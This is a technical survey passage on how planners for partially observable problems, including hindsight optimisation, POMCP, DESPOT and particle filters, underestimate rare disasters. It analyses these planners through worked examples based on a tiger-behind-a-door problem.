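Mercier and Van Hentenryck (2007), in *Performance Analysis of Online Anticipatory Algorithms for Large Multistage Stochastic Integer Programs*, separate the error from sampling and the error from foresight. Let O(a) be the best return in a scenario after first action a. Their anticipatory gap for a decision is

E[max O(a)] − max E[O(a)]

where both maxima are over the first action. (Their paper prints the two terms in the opposite order at one point, which would make the gap negative.) The gap is what the agent loses by having to choose this one action without foresight, if it could have foresight from then on.

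The global anticipatory gap is the sum of these gaps along the worst course of decisions. Mercier and Van Hentenryck prove that the planner's average return is below that of an agent with perfect foresight by at most the global gap plus a sampling error. Increasing the number of scenarios shrinks the sampling error exponentially but does not reduce the gap.

The room example shows why checking the gap only at the current step is not enough. At the first decision, entering is best in every scenario, so the gap is zero. Inside, the gap is 10 − (−90.1) = 100.1, which is exactly how far the agent falls short of perfect foresight. Mercier and Van Hentenryck show that the planner can estimate the gap at its current state using only the scenarios it has already solved. But that estimate would be zero outside the room, just before the agent makes the fatal choice to enter.

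The expected value of perfect information, another common measure, is also a poor warning. It is the difference between the best return with foresight and the best return without it. At the start these are 10 and 5, so perfect information is worth only 5 points, but a planner that wrongly assumes it will have that information loses 95.1. Mercier and Van Hentenryck construct a three-stage problem that also combines a low value of perfect information with a high global gap.

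They attribute the method's success in practice to the gap being small in many applications. In one example, a router sends one data packet per step, and packets have values from 1 to 8 and expire after two steps. The global gap is less than 5.55% of the value achievable with perfect foresight, because a wrong choice can lose no more than the value of a packet. For harder problems, they measure how often the chosen decision is also the best one in an individual scenario. This consensus rate averaged about 80% in a hotel-reservation problem and 90% in packet scheduling.

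High consensus implies a small gap only if a wrong decision causes only a small loss. Mercier and Van Hentenryck note that the argument is useless for "problems with high penalty states". Inside the room, opening the right door is best in 99% of scenarios, but the remaining 1% accounts for nearly all the loss.

Rare penalties also weaken the result on sampling error. For a choice between two actions, the bound on the probability of picking the worse one is exp(−K · g²/2σ²), where K is the number of sampled scenarios, g is the difference between the actions' average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. When the choice is between opening the right-hand door and listening again after one sound from the left, g is 16.8 and σ is about 422, so it takes about 5,800 scenarios to bring the bound below 1%. The bound also relies on the central limit theorem, whose approximation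 is unreliable for samples with rare penalties.

The problem gets worse when the agent's actions determine what it observes. Dooms and Van Hentenryck studied such a case in project scheduling, where the agent could not control the uncertainty itself, and found a much larger anticipatory gap than in the earlier applications. With techniques to reduce the gap, their planner still outperformed the leading dynamic-programming method, so a large gap is not always a reason to abandon the approach.

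### Uncertainty that the agent cannot influence

Hindsight is most useful when the agent's actions affect neither the unknowns nor whether the agent observes them. For example, a cloud operator's choice of server for a program does not change which requests come next, and the operator will see those requests either way. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) analyses such problems, in which the agent knows everything except the future inputs.

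The hindsight bias of a decision is the overestimate for the action the planner chooses minus the overestimate for the action that is truly best. If the two overestimates are equal, even if both are large, the bias is zero and the choice is correct. The total loss is at most the sum of the biases at the states the planner visits. In the room problem, the planner overestimates the value of entering by 100.1 and the value of the sure reward by zero, so the bias is 100.1. The actual loss is 95.1.

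The hindsight planner came within 3% of the optimum for 5, 10 and 100 candidates in a hiring problem, where an employer accepts or rejects candidates one at a time and can hire three in five. It came within 5% in an airline seat sales problem. Sinclair and colleagues then trained neural networks on hindsight values to assign virtual machines to physical ones in a commercial cloud. On data from five clusters over 44 days, the trained policy saved between 0.02 and 3.20 physical machines on average compared with the production method. The saving was statistically significant in three of the clusters.

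The method can be unsafe even when the agent cannot influence the uncertainty, as in the room problem and the tiger problem, where the agent cannot move the tiger. Sinclair and colleagues prove that in some problems of this class the planner's loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their good results depend on the bias being small, which they could prove for the hiring and airline problems but not for the cloud problem.

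In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) tested hindsight optimisation against a hidden opponent. A navy ship protects four cargo ships from one to three submarines on a 7 by 7 grid, and its sonar detects submarines only in its own cell or adjacent cells. Each move adds a penalty of 1, the first hit on a cargo ship adds 20, and losing the ship adds another 80. At each step, the planner samples 30 possible worlds and plans five steps ahead in each. Over 200 random maps, it had a lower average penalty than fixed patrols, a reactive strategy and a version of itself that never updated its belief. Only a planner that could see the submarines did better.

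The ship also began to patrol, though it was not programmed to. Its sonar works automatically at every step, so the ship searches simply by going where submarines might be, and its patrols need not be deliberate information gathering. The task never requires the ship to give up anything for information, and the worst losses are neither rare nor enormous. A wrong belief could still mislead the planner. In one run, it gave no weight to the possibility of submarines, so the ship stayed still until two cargo ships came under attack at the same time.

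### Removing the advantage of foresight

*POND-Hindsight* (Olsen, 2011) limits clairvoyance by hiding the state during planning. It samples future observations instead of future states and updates a belief along each simulated path. The planner may benefit from advance access to observations, but it never has access to the state. In the room there is nothing to observe before a door opens, so such a planner would have to evaluate both doors under the original belief and would calculate −90.1. Olsen's planner ranked in the middle of six entries at the 2011 probabilistic planning competition. He attributes its failures to a greedy search and a heuristic that was sometimes misleading.

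Another approach, known as information relaxation, keeps the state visible to the planner but penalises plans that use it. Brown, Smith and Sun developed the idea in 2010. The planner subtracts a penalty from the return in each scenario before choosing the best actions. The penalty must average zero for every policy that does not use future information, so these policies keep their true values, while plans that exploit foresight lose some of their advantage. The average of the penalised optima is still at least the true value, but it can be much closer than the average without penalties.

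In the room example, an ideal penalty for opening a door is the door's return in the scenario minus its expected return. For the right door, this is 10 − (−90.1) = 100.1 if the tiger is on the left and −10,000 − (−90.1) = −9,909.9 if it is on the right. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, these penalties sum to zero. Subtracting the penalty makes the right door worth −90.1 and the left door −98.9 in every scenario, so knowing the tiger's location no longer helps. The planner then values the room correctly and takes the 5.

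| Penalty | Hindsight value of the room | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | Enter |
| Half the ideal penalty | −40.1 | Take the 5 |
| Ideal penalty | −90.1 | Take the 5 |

Computing an ideal penalty requires the expected returns that the planner is trying to find, but the table shows that a rough penalty can be good enough. Sinclair and colleagues point out that, in practice, somebody has to design the penalties by hand and each scenario must remain easy to solve once they are included. Omission also affects the penalties. If the sample leaves out the right-hand tiger, the planner estimates the right door's expected return as +10. The penalty for that door is then zero in every sampled scenario, and the planner again values the room at +10.

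### How much the agent can really learn

Hindsight optimisation assumes that the agent will learn everything, whereas an open-loop plan fixes all actions in advance, as if the agent would learn nothing. A closed-loop policy lies between the two because it reacts to the observations the agent actually receives. In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) start from the value of information, defined as the closed-loop value minus the open-loop value. This difference is never negative, because an agent can always ignore its observations.

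In the two tiger problems, if the agent must eventually open a door, the assumptions lead to these values:

| What the planner assumes | Listening allowed | Room without listening |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns nothing | −90.1 | −90.1 |
| The agent learns what it can observe | about 5.1 | −90.1 |
| The state is visible after the first action | 9 | +10 |

When listening is available, observations are worth about 95 points, and assuming the state is visible overestimates the value by only about 4. The room provides no observations, so a planner that checked the value of information there would find it to be zero, fall back on a fixed plan, and get the right answer.

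Laouar and colleagues use the comparison to save computation. Their planner considers observations only where they improve the value by more than a chosen fraction κ, and otherwise plans without them. This reduces the number of histories in the search, and the planner outperformed others on several benchmarks. It errs by giving the agent too little information, whereas hindsight optimisation gives it too much.

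They prove that the resulting error over d steps is at most

κ · R_max/(1 − γ) · (1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and a penalty of 10,000, the limit approaches 40,000 points over long horizons. A bound that loose cannot tell a safe decision from a disastrous one, although the actual error may be far smaller.

A planner must also estimate the value of information from its samples. If none of the sampled scenarios has the tiger behind the right door, opening that door at once returns 10 in all of them, and listening first only subtracts a point. The planner then estimates the value of information as zero and opens the door without listening, even though listening could have revealed the tiger.

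## How search trees come to favour plans whose disasters were not drawn

A planner that avoids hindsight and has an unbiased estimate for every plan can still overrate the plan it picks, because it picks the one with the highest estimate, which is usually high partly by chance. When disasters are rare, a dangerous plan can look good because its sample contains no disasters. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely this is to happen to at least one dangerous plan.

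### Why the winning estimate is too high on average

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for analysts who rank alternatives by estimated value and choose the highest. They should expect the chosen alternative to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Over many repetitions, each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

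The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the winner then depends less on luck. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced their figures for this effect after finding an error in their simulation, but the pattern remained.

Mak, Morton and Wood proved a related result in 1999 for planners that draw K scenarios and maximise the average return over them. The expected value of that maximum is never below the true optimum, and it never rises as K grows. It never rises because leaving out each of K + 1 scenarios in turn gives K + 1 smaller sets, and the best plan for the full set scores no better on any smaller set than that set's own best plan. The full set's maximum is therefore at most the average of the smaller sets' maxima.

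With K = 1, the expected maximum is the hindsight value, so selection bias starts at the full bias of hindsight optimisation. For a finite set of plans, it disappears as K grows.

### Ten risky plans and a safe one

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 5 or choose one of ten risky plans. Each risky plan has a 0.01 probability of a disaster that returns −10,000, and otherwise returns 10. The ten disasters are independent. Each risky plan has an expected return of −90.1, so the agent should take the 5.

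Suppose a planner can choose a safe plan that returns 5 or one of ten risky plans, each of which independently returns 10 with probability 0.99 and −10,000 with probability 0.01. The planner draws 100 scenarios and picks the plan with the highest average return. A risky plan averages 10 if its disaster is not drawn and −90.1 or less if it is, so the planner picks the safe plan only if all ten disasters appear in the sample. Each risky plan has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of showing no disaster, and the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 1 − (1 − 0.366)¹⁰, or 99%. On average, the planner estimates a return of 9.9 for the plan it picks, but the true expected return is −89.1.

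| Number of risky plans | Chance of choosing one, K = 100 | Chance of choosing one, K = 500 | Scenarios needed to bring the chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% | about 460 |
| 10 | 99% | 6.4% | about 690 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 48% | about 920 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | about 1,150 |

Sampling more scenarios corrects this error, and the number required grows slowly with the number of plans. It is roughly ln(m/δ)/p for m plans, a disaster probability of p and a permitted error probability of δ. But a search tree can contain an enormous number of plans. For the 3¹⁰²³ ten-step policies of the previous section, the formula gives about 113,000 scenarios if each policy has a 1% chance of disaster.

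That figure is an upper limit, since many policies share risks. If a single event triggered the disaster in all ten risky plans, the samples would show the disaster in all of them or in none, and the planner would choose a risky plan only 37% of the time.

Testing the winner on 100 fresh scenarios removes the selection bias, because the new sample played no part in the choice. The new sample can still miss the disaster by chance, and a dangerous winner passes the test 37% of the time. If the planner discards each plan that fails and tests the next, it is selecting again. The chance that at least one of the ten plans passes both rounds is 76%, the same as with 200 scenarios from the start.

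Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand. Suppose the planner's prior knowledge is equivalent to 100 earlier scenarios, one of them a disaster. After 100 more draws without a disaster, it would put the risk at 1 in 200 and value the plan at −40, so it would choose the option valued at 5 instead. The correction works here because the prior is right, but the planner cannot confirm that from clean draws.

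### Sparse sampling

Tree searches repeat this kind of selection at every future decision. The simplest case is sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng developed for problems with visible states and McAllester and Singh adapted to POMDPs. For each action at the current belief, the planner draws C observations from the simulator, computes the belief resulting from each, and repeats the procedure from there down to a fixed depth. It then sets the value of a belief to the maximum, over actions, of the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the sampled next beliefs.

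With 3 actions, 10 sampled observations and a depth of 5, the tree has about 24 million end points. Ross and colleagues note that the method's guarantee requires too many samples for real-time use, though its returns are usually good with many fewer. Their explanation is that the observations that most affect an action's value are the probable ones, which a small sample is likely to include.

A rare disaster can have a large effect on an action's value despite its low probability. An observation with probability 0.001 that leads to a loss of 10,000 lowers the action's value by 10 points, as much as the gain from opening a safe door. A planner that draws ten observations will miss this one 99% of the time.

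The version that Ross and colleagues describe has one safeguard. It computes the immediate reward from the whole belief instead of a sampled state, so it values opening the right-hand door after one left sound at the correct −7.8, whether or not it has sampled a state with the tiger behind that door. The only disasters it can miss are those that follow an observation it did not sample.

### POMCP

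POMCP, the planner that Silver and Veness introduced, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It builds its tree one simulation at a time and runs more simulations on the actions that have done well so far. Each simulation starts from a state drawn from the belief and has four stages.

1. Select: at each history already in the tree, choose an action by its average return so far plus a bonus for actions with few tries.
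2. Expand: on reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Simulate: continue from there with a simple default policy.
4. Back up: add the resulting return to the running average of every action taken along the path.

When time runs out, the agent executes the action with the highest average. In its usual form, the selection rule chooses the action that maximises

Q̂(h, a) + c · √( ln N(h) / N(h, a) )

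where Q̂(h, a) is the average return of action a after history h, N(h) counts the simulations that have passed through h, N(h, a) counts those that took a there, and c sets the size of the bonus.

POMCP takes a maximum when it chooses an action, but it passes back up the tree an average that includes simulations that tried bad actions only to explore them. Suppose the agent has heard three left sounds, so that opening the right-hand door is worth 9.4 and opening the left-hand one about −100. If one simulation in ten opens the left-hand door and the rest open the right-hand one, the average for that history is −1.5, although an agent that acted well would get 9.4.

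This bias is always downward. Each simulation follows some policy that uses only past simulations and simulated observations, so neither its expected return nor the expected average over many simulations can exceed the optimal value. The bias shrinks as the search concentrates on the best action, but this can take a very long time.

Ye and colleagues built a small problem that shows how long POMCP can overlook a good plan. A person crosses a dark bridge in ten forward steps, each with a reward of −1 except the last, which has a reward of 0. Calling for rescue from position x gives −20 − x. With a discount factor of 0.95, crossing from the start is worth −7.40. POMCP's default policy calls for rescue immediately, so one step forward followed by that policy is worth −20.95, compared with −20 for calling at once. The first step therefore looks worse than calling until the search has tried an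 almost complete crossing. POMCP averaged −20.00, while DESPOT, with the same default policy, averaged the optimal −7.40. Moves on the bridge always succeed, so rare events did not cause POMCP's failure.

### How one early disaster can end the search for a good action

The selection rule tends to correct overestimates more than underestimates. It runs more simulations of an action that looks better than it is, and these tend to expose the action's disaster. Underestimated actions get few simulations, so their estimates may stay wrong.

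Instead of running 100 scenarios for each of the ten risky plans, the planner can spend the same 1,000 simulations by always trying a plan with the highest average so far. It keeps testing plans that have shown no disaster and drops each one when a disaster appears. It then chooses a risky plan only if the 1,000 simulations contain fewer than ten disasters. This lowers the probability of choosing a risky plan from 99% under equal sampling to about 46%.

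The disadvantage appears when a plan with a rare disaster is worth taking. After two left sounds, opening the right-hand door is worth 6.9. Suppose the alternative is worth a certain 5. If the tiger appears once in the first n simulations, the door's average value is 10 − 10,010/n, which is below 5 when n is below 2,002. There is a 47% chance that a tiger appears that early, and a search without an exploration bonus would then never try the door again.

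The bonus is meant to bring such actions back, but it must be large enough relative to the penalty. If a tiger appears in the first ten simulations, the door's average falls to −991. With c = 1,000, the search needs more than 20,000 simulations before it tries the door again. With c = 100, the number of simulations needed has more than 400 digits. With c = 10,000, the search tries the door again almost immediately, but the bonus outweighs ordinary differences of a few points between actions. The search then spreads its simulations almost evenly, which makes the downward bias worse.

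In practice, researchers tune c by trial. Ye and colleagues chose it separately for each problem from values between 1 and 10,000. Luo and colleagues also tuned it as well as they could, but POMCP still did worse than DESPOT, averaging −5.60 against −2.20 on their rare-tiger problem and −17.11 against −11.09 on their landmine task. Both planners rarely sample the dangerous states, so the averages alone do not show how much of POMCP's additional loss came from its search rule.

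### DESPOT

Like the simplest sampling planner, DESPOT evaluates every plan on the same K scenarios, drawn in advance. Its tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in those scenarios. All K scenarios begin at the root. After each action, they split up by the observation each one produces, and the scenarios that reach a history approximate the belief there.

With 3 actions, 50 possible observations and a depth of 5, a full tree has about 76 billion end points, while a DESPOT with 500 scenarios has at most about 120,000. The practical version builds only the promising parts of the DESPOT. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on each history's value, often using the hindsight value as the upper bound, and explores where the gap between them is largest.

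At each history, DESPOT averages over the scenarios that reach it and takes the maximum over actions. Unlike POMCP, it passes this maximum back up the tree.

| Planner | What it averages over | What it passes up the tree | Typical error in that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse sampling | Sampled observations | The best action's estimate | Too high |
| POMCP | All simulations through the history | The average, including exploration | Too low |
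| DESPOT | The scenarios that reach the history | The best action's estimate | Too high |

Suppose the choice between the ten risky plans and the sure 5 comes later in the tree. Its true value is 5. If 100 scenarios reach it, DESPOT values it at 10 in 99% of cases. The search that always tries the best-looking plan would pass a value up the tree that averages about −78 over repeated runs, because most of its simulations test risky plans. DESPOT might give up a safe option to reach this choice, and the other search might reject a safe route.

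DESPOT avoids the hindsight planner's mistake in the room with two doors because all its scenarios share one history there, so it has to open the same door in each of them. With enough scenarios, it finds the correct value of −90.1. This protection weakens as the tree branches and fewer scenarios share each history. When only one scenario reaches a history, that scenario determines everything that follows, so DESPOT plans from there with full hindsight.

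The dangerous scenarios run out quickly even in the rare-tiger problem, which has only two possible sounds. If the search starts with 500 scenarios and no evidence, the branch on which every sound comes from the left develops as follows.

| Left sounds so far | Average number of scenarios left | Average number with the tiger on the right | Chance that none has it | True value of opening the right door |
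|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5 | 0.7% | −90.1 |
| 1 | 422 | 0.75 | 47% | −7.8 |
| 2 | 358 | 0.11 | 89% | +6.9 |
| 3 | 304 | 0.02 | 98% | +9.4 |

The search makes a separate choice at each of these histories. If the first branch is clean, it plans to open the door after one sound. Otherwise it plans to listen again, and probably finds the next branch clean. The agent does not execute these later choices, because it draws new scenarios at its next step, but they still raise the estimated value of every earlier action that leads to them.

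### A penalty on the size of the plan

Ye and colleagues call this kind of selection overfitting, the term for a model that fits its sample better than it fits the world. Their example is an adventurer who drives along a row of five cells towards a treasure. Each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, which ends the trip with a penalty of 10. The treasure is worth between 101 and 150, and a sensor reports its value correctly 70% of the time. Staying put is optimal because driving all the way yields about −2.65 on average.

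They built 1,000 trees from 500 scenarios each. With two possible treasure values, and therefore two sensor readings, every tree ranked the right action first. With 50 possible values, about half the trees wrongly ranked driving first. By Ye and colleagues' count, the readings divided the scenarios so finely that only about five remained on each branch after the first step.

A rough calculation shows how this makes driving look attractive. With five scenarios on a branch and three moves to go, there is a 51% chance that no vehicle reaches the treasure in any of them. The planner chooses to stop on such branches and continue on the others. A real adventurer cannot tell the two kinds of branch apart, but making this choice once raises the estimated value of driving from −2.65 to about −0.3. Similar choices at later steps raise it further.

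DESPOT's remedy is to maximise a penalised score

V̂_π − λ|π|

where |π| is the number of histories at which the plan specifies an action of its own, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Everywhere else the agent follows a default policy, which adds nothing to the size. The penalty falls hardest on branches with few scenarios. With λ = 0.1 and 500 scenarios, and leaving discounting aside, one more decision on a branch with five scenarios has to raise the average return there by at least 10 points. On a branch with 250 scenarios, 0.2 points are enough.

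With the penalty, the adventurer always stayed put and averaged 0, compared with −6.06 without it. On Pocman, a version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts and 1,024 possible observations, the penalty raised the average return from 270 to 318. It helped little on problems with few observations, and for some of them the best λ was zero.

The penalty guards against elaborate plans that fit the sample, but a dangerous plan can also be very short. Opening the right-hand door takes one decision, whereas listening first and then opening a door takes three. If the sample contains no tiger on the right, opening already looks better than listening, and the penalty widens the gap. Whether the penalty makes the planner safer therefore depends largely on the default policy. If that policy brakes or calls for help, a strong penalty makes the planner more cautious, but if it continues as before, the penalty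 can remove the extra decision that would have avoided the disaster.

Ye and colleagues choose λ by running the planner on separate training problems and keeping the value that performs best. If the disaster is too rare to occur in those runs, it has no effect on which λ they choose.

### What DESPOT's error bound gives for the rare tiger

The penalty comes from a theorem about all the plans in the tree at once. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their size, and the number of scenarios needed to guard against a lucky winner grows with the logarithm of the number of plans, so it grows roughly in proportion to plan size. For rewards between 0 and R_max, Ye and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − τ, every plan π in the tree satisfies

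V_π ≥ (1 − α)/(1 + α) · V̂_π − R_max/((1 + α)(1 − γ)) · ( ln(4/τ) + |π| ln(KD|A||Z|) ) / (αK)

Here D is the depth of the tree, |A| and |Z| are the numbers of actions and observations, and α is any number between 0 and 1.

The following figures are calculated from this formula; Ye and colleagues do not report them. Adding 10,000 to every reward in the rare-tiger problem puts the rewards between 0 and 10,010. The calculation uses γ = 0.95, D = 90, α = 0.5, τ = 0.05 and a plan of size 3, which is to listen once and then open the door that sounds safe.

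- With K = 500, the logarithm of KD|A||Z| = 270,000 is 12.51, and the last fraction is (4.38 + 37.52)/250 = 0.168.
- The factor in front of it is 10,010/(1.5 × 0.05), or about 133,500.
- The subtracted term is therefore about 22,400 points, and each further decision in the plan adds about 6,700.
- Bringing the term below 10 points takes about 1.8 million scenarios.

The first factor weakens the bound even more. The shift gives a plan worth about zero a value of about 200,000, and α = 0.5 multiplies its estimate by one third. A smaller α reduces this loss but enlarges the second term. To keep the two losses below 10 points in total, the best choice of α is about 0.0000125, and roughly 330 billion scenarios are then required under the formula.

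None of this shows that DESPOT needs so many scenarios. With the ordinary penalty of 100, the subtracted term is still about 250 points at K = 500, and planners handle that version of the problem well. The bound has to hold for every plan in the tree and every way returns could vary within their range, so it is far looser than most problems require. It is mainly useful for justifying the form of DESPOT's regularisation penalty. The term is proportional to R_max, so a disaster a thousand times worse makes it a thousand times larger, even if the disaster never happens. Luo and colleagues extend the theorem to importance sampling by multiplying the same term by the largest weight a scenario can receive.

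### Finite-time bounds for a corrected POMCP

Silver and Veness showed that POMCP finds the optimal action if the number of simulations grows without limit, but not how large its error is after a few thousand. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, give what they describe as the first probabilistic finite-time bounds for Monte Carlo tree search in POMDPs. They know of only one earlier finite-time result for such searches, which was deterministic and covered only discrete problems.

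The difficulty is that POMCP's simulations are not independent draws from one distribution. Its policy changes as it learns, and each choice of action depends on earlier returns, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Kong and Indelman replace the logarithmic bonus with one that grows faster. In its default form it is

c · N(h)^(1/4) / √N(h, a)

A search with this bonus returns sooner to an action that had unlucky results. In the earlier example of a tiger in the first ten simulations, with c = 100, it tries the door again after about a million simulations, whereas with the logarithmic bonus it would effectively never do so. But Kong and Indelman scale c to the largest possible return. With c = 10,000 and 1,000 simulations divided equally among three actions, the bonus is about 3,100 points, so differences of a few points still have almost no effect on which action the search chooses.

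For the corrected planner they prove that, after n simulations, the estimated value V̂ₙ at the root satisfies

Pr( V̂ₙ − V* ≥ z/√n ) ≤ β · z^(−ξ)

for every z of at least 1, with the same limit for errors in the other direction. V* is the optimal value, and ξ determines how quickly large errors become unlikely. The constant β depends on the depth of the tree, the number of actions, the largest possible return, the gap between the best and second-best actions, and the probability of the rarest observation.

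That last dependence comes from the assumption that, after every history and action, each observation that can occur has at least some fixed probability φ. The assumption sets no minimum probability for hidden states. The rare-tiger problem satisfies it because each sound always has a probability of about 0.15 or more, however unlikely it is that the tiger is on the right.

β then has to account for the rarity of the disaster. Suppose the only action is to open the right-hand door after one left sound. With 500 simulations, the estimate has a 41% chance of being 17.8 points too high. For ξ = 2, the inequality can hold only if β is at least 65,000. With that value, the formula requires 26,000 simulations to keep the error below 10 points with 95% confidence. This calculation gives only a minimum for β, so the theorem's constant could be much larger.

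Some dangers are signalled by a rare observation, such as an alarm that sounds once in 100,000 steps. The theorem still applies, but φ can be no larger than 0.00001. Kong and Indelman do not say how quickly β grows as φ falls. It must grow somewhat if the alarm affects the plan's value, because 5,000 simulations of that step have a 95% chance of never sampling the alarm, and a valid bound has to allow for that.

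Their experiment used a much milder problem, three-step navigation with rewards between 0 and 1. They set β to 2 and ran 5,000 simulations per search. At confidence levels of 80% to 90%, the error bound was about 2.0, while the largest possible return was about 2.85. The bound included a second error term because the planner grouped similar readings from a continuous sensor. In ten-step runs, the planner performed about as well as an existing method without guarantees, averaging 6.04 against 6.09.

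Kong and Indelman mixed 5% of uniform random noise into the sensor model so that no reading would be too rare. This is harmless in a test problem, but it can change the right decision when rare readings are warnings. Suppose a danger has probability 0.001 and an alarm sounds if and only if the danger is present, so an agent that hears it should be certain of the danger. If a designer gives the alarm a 1% chance of sounding in safe states, so that φ can be larger and the bound tighter, hearing it raises the agent's belief in the danger to only about 9%.

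## How the agent's belief can lose an unlikely but dangerous state

Every planner described so far draws its scenarios from a belief, and most of the calculations have used the exact belief. In large problems the agent has to approximate its belief, usually with a set of sampled states called particles. If no particle represents a dangerous state, no simulation can start there, however many the planner runs.

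### Tracking the present with particles

A particle filter approximates the belief with N sampled states, called particles, and estimates a state's probability as the share of particles in that state. After each action and observation, it updates the particles using a sampled version of Bayes' rule.

1. Propagate: for each particle, draw a next state from the simulator, given the action the agent took.
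2. Weight: give each new particle a weight equal to the probability of the actual observation in its state.
3. Resample: draw N particles from the weighted set, with replacement, each with a probability proportional to its weight.

Resampling usually copies a particle with a large weight several times and often drops one with a small weight. Thrun, Langford and Verma recall in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters* that the particle set approaches the exact belief as the number of particles N grows.

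POMCP, the tree search that Silver and Veness introduced, can take its particles from its own search. Each simulation passes through a series of possible histories, and the planner stores the simulated state at each one. After the agent acts and receives a real observation, the states stored at the matching history become its next belief. This adds almost no computation, but the number of particles depends on how many simulations reached that history, so an unlikely observation leaves the agent with fewer. For example, if 900 of 1,000 simulations begin by listening in the rare-tiger problem, about 759 of them produce a left sound and 141 a right sound.

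### A thousand particles and four sounds

Suppose the agent in the rare-tiger problem has heard two left sounds and holds 1,000 particles drawn from the exact belief. The chance of a tiger on the right is 0.000314, so an average of 0.31 particles place it there, and there is a 73% chance that none do. A filter that starts with 1,000 particles from the initial belief and resamples after each sound ends up with none slightly more often, in about 75% of runs, because if the first resampling removes them all, the second cannot restore them.

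Now suppose the doors stay locked until the agent has heard four sounds, and the next two come from the right. The four sounds cancel out, so the exact belief returns to 0.01 and opening the right door is worth −90.1. But a filter that has no states with the tiger on the right can only reweight states with the tiger on the left. Its belief stays at zero however many more sounds come from the right, and every simulation of opening the right door returns 10.

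| Sounds heard | Exact chance of a tiger on the right | Chance according to the filter | True value of opening the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two left | 0.000314 | 0 | +6.9 |
| Two left, two right | 0.01 | 0 | −90.1 |
| Two left, four right | 0.245 | 0 | about −2,440 |
| Two left, six right | 0.912 | 0 | about −9,120 |

In the remaining 27% of cases, the filter overestimates the danger. Usually one of its 1,000 particles has the tiger on the right, which gives that state a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.000314. After two sounds from the right, the probability rises to 3.1% instead of 1%.

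Omission is a much smaller problem here than particle depletion. A planner that draws 500 scenarios from the exact belief, which gives the tiger a probability of 0.01, misses the tiger only 0.7% of the time, and it draws new scenarios at the next decision. If it draws from the depleted particle set instead, it misses the tiger at every decision, however many scenarios it uses.

The loss also appears to matter little when it happens. After two left sounds, ignoring the possibility that the tiger is on the right raises the estimated value of opening the right-hand door by only 3.1 points. Such an unlikely state is worth keeping mostly because later evidence may support it.

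How long the error lasts depends on how the world changes. The tiger never moves, so a particle with the tiger on the left can't turn into one with the tiger on the right. If the hidden danger were an engine that fails with probability 0.001 at each step, propagating 1,000 particles with working engines would produce about one with a failed engine per step. Permanent loss is mainly a threat when the unknown is a fixed fact, such as a blocked road or a disease the patient already has.

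### When no particle fits the observation

The tiger filter's output doesn't reveal the loss, because a right sound has probability 0.15 even with the tiger on the left. A more reliable sensor can make the failure obvious. The alarm from the previous section, for example, sounds if and only if a danger with probability 0.001 is present. With 1,000 particles, there is a 37% chance that none contains the danger. If the alarm then sounds, every particle gets a weight of zero and the filter has nothing to resample. POMCP also has no particles for the new belief if none of its simulations produced the observation, because the set stored for that history is empty.

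The program can at least detect that something has gone wrong, but it then needs a fallback, such as a default action or a return to the initial belief. If the alarm also sounded in 1% of safe states, all the safe particles would receive equal positive weights, and the filter would continue with the probability of danger at zero instead of the correct value of about 9%.

In *Missingness-MDPs*, Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026) ran into this kind of collapse while comparing planners. In their problems, the agent sees each feature of the state either exactly or not at all. One task simulates a doctor who decides when to test and treat an infected patient, whose heart rate and severity of infection may be missing from the record. In the other, a predator chases prey that it sometimes cannot see. Exact readings make collapse more likely, because a recorded heart rate rules out every particle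 with a different value.

Wendland and colleagues' method learns from past data how often features go missing, then uses a standard solver to compute a policy in advance. They used POMCP as a baseline, with 1,000 simulations per decision, and averaged the results over 2,000 episodes. Their software updated the belief separately instead of reusing particles from the search. Whenever POMCP's belief collapsed because of an unseen observation, they gave POMCP the true belief.

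They did this to make POMCP competitive, but it still performed significantly worse than their method on both tasks. Their comparison is more convincing because POMCP lost despite the help. However, POMCP's score is a poor guide to how it would do on its own. It had access to an exact belief when its particle filter collapsed, and people use particle filters largely because they cannot compute that belief. Without the help, the result would depend on how often the filter collapsed and on the fallback.

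Supplying the true belief also does not correct losses that cause no collapse, because a filter can lose a dangerous state and still hold particles that fit every observation. Neither of these tasks was built around a rare disaster. Anyone comparing published scores should therefore check how each planner handles an empty particle set, and should not take a good score as evidence that the filter keeps rare states.

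### Keeping more particles or putting some back

The simplest remedy is to use more particles. In the rare-tiger problem, a filter that resamples after each sound needs about 16,000 particles to have a 99% chance of keeping at least one with the tiger on the right after two left sounds. Each additional left sound increases that number almost sixfold.

Resampling less often can take much less computation. The filter in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* resamples only when its effective sample size falls below a threshold. The effective sample size is 1/Σwᵢ², where the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and it equals the number of particles when all weights are equal. With 1,000 particles, ten of them with the tiger on the right, it is still about 991 after two left sounds. The filter would keep all ten with small weights, so two right sounds would restore their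 original share.

This works because the sounds barely distinguish between the other 990 particles. If the particles also had to track a robot's position, a precise position reading could leave most of them with tiny weights. The filter would then have to resample, which could remove every particle that includes the tiger.

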